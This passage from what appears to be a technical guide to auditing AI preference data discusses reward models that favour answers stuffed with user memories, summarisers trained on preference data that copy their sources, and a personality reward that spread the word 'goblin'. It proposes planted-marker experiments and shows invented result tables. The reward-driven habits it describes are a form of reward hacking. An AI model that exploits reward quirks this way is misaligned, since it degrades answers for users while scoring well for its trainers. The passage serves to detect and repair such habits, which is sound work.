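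In 291 comparisons where people had a clear preference, the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 chose the answer with memories 81.1% of the time, while people chose it 45.0% of the time. The model agreed with people in 52.9% of cases, compared with about 47% expected by chance at those rates. When the researchers removed the memories from its input but left the responses unchanged, it mostly preferred the other answers. Its preference must therefore have depended on how the response related to the memories, as in the profile swaps described earlier. Training a policy with this reward model would probably make needless personal details more common, but the researchers didn't train one.

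Other studies show that the habit has causes besides preference training. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve stored facts even when they are irrelevant, and that models pay too much attention to them. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also finds widespread over-personalisation and links it to irrelevant memories in the input. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only how the prompt presented the memories, grouping them by area of life instead of listing them together. Across seven models, the best format reduced the leakage of memories into unrelated areas by 8.8% on average.

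These studies compare models, prompts or memory systems, so none of them shows that augmented preference pairs cause needless personal detail in responses. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the suspect pairs. Pairs like those in subset B could plausibly be a cause, but the evidence is indirect.

### Copying the source text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) provides earlier evidence that preference-trained policies copy text from their input. Its summarisers, trained by reinforcement learning on human judgments, mostly copied from the article they were summarising. The researchers note one advantage, which is that a model that only copies can easily avoid false statements. People supplied the labels, so augmentation can't explain the copying.

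Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, made preference pairs by having a model summarise each text twice. The chosen summary came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, and the rejected one from random sampling. Beam search tends to stay closer to the source.

After DPO on these pairs, GPT-J's summaries of Reddit posts also moved closer to the source. Their average BARTScore, which measures how probable a summary is given the source, rose from −1.25 to −1.10, and a measure of factual consistency rose from 89.2 to 91.6. Overlap with the human-written summaries fell slightly, from 26.7 to 26.1. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern, but LLaMA2-7B hardly changed. More copying would produce these results, but so would more faithful paraphrasing. Counting the longest run of words that each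 summary shares with its source would help distinguish copying from paraphrasing.

### Counting a marker

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that an auditor can learn a lot by counting one word. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style setting, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the reward for this personality scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same task in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

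OpenAI then tracked the words during training, with and without the personality's prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. The cause was a reward signal, not augmented pairs, but an auditor of such pairs should also test the policy on prompts unlike those in the suspect subset. The habit can also return through later data, since OpenAI found many of these words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

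Before such a habit appears, an auditor can plant a harmless marker in a small training run to measure how strongly a given training method amplifies a cue. A fixed phrase like the one in the RRM experiment tests for surface marks. A test for copying from a profile needs a marker that differs between users.

For example, the auditor takes 2,000 pairs from subset A of the invented dataset and adds a one-line profile with a randomly chosen favourite colour to each prompt. An editor works the colour into 200 chosen responses. In a control version, the editor works it into 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses, so that mentioning it doesn't predict the label. The auditor trains a small policy on each version and asks each policy 1,000 new questions unrelated to colour.

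Suppose the starting policy mentions the user's colour in 1% of its answers, the control policy in 2% and the policy with the planted cue in 24%. Training with the cue in a tenth of the pairs has then made the policy mention the colour often. The auditor can apply a proposed repair to the planted data, without using knowledge of the planted cue, and train again. A fall from 24% to 3% would be good evidence that the repair works on cues of this kind. It wouldn't prove that the repair removes the cues already in the dataset, which may be subtler. The auditor leaves the planted pairs out of the final training data.

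### Comparing policies before and after training

The auditor next compares full-size policies trained on different versions of the invented dataset. Each gets the same questions in the same prompt format, because format alone can change how often a model mentions personal details.

Many of the questions need to be ones for which the profile is irrelevant. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) has useful examples, such as an explanation of how language models work that should not open with the user's taste in food. The auditor writes 600 questions of this kind and 600 for which the profile matters, then counts the answers that mention a personal detail. For the last row of the table, the auditor asks 600 questions without a profile and counts the answers that begin by restating the question.

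| Measure (invented) | Before training | All 10,000 pairs | Without subset B | Repaired pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal detail, profile irrelevant | 12% | 47% | 13% | 14% |
| Personal detail, profile relevant | 58% | 83% | 60% | 79% |
| Restates the question | 9% | 10% | 9% | 17% |

Needless personal details became about four times as common after training on all the pairs, and leaving out subset B removed almost all the increase. The published studies lack this comparison. Reversing B's labels, as Blank and colleagues did with the OLMo 3 pairs, would be a further check.

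The repair kept most of the increase where the profile matters, but it also made the policy restate the question more often, by about four standard errors. If the repaired data include mismatched pairs, these may have taught the policy a copying rule. In that case, the auditor can draw the off-topic responses in those pairs from similar prompts and retrain the policy.

Counts don't show whether a habit makes answers worse, so people also compare answers from the original and repaired policies. They see the question, the profile and the two answers, with the answers in random order and the overlap scores and policy names hidden. Otherwise they might look for repetition and mark it down even when it helps. They first say which answer they would rather receive, then whether any personal detail was useful.

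One judgment per pair is a noisy measure. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. People in that study also tended to prefer longer answers with more headings, so the auditor should report results separately for answers of similar length and format.

Suppose people compare answers from the original and repaired policies on 300 questions for which the profile is irrelevant. They prefer the repaired policy's answer in 171 cases, the original's in 84, and neither in 45. The repair has then improved the answers as well as the counts. If the same people don't care whether an answer restates the question, the dataset's makers may decide to accept that habit instead of changing the data again.
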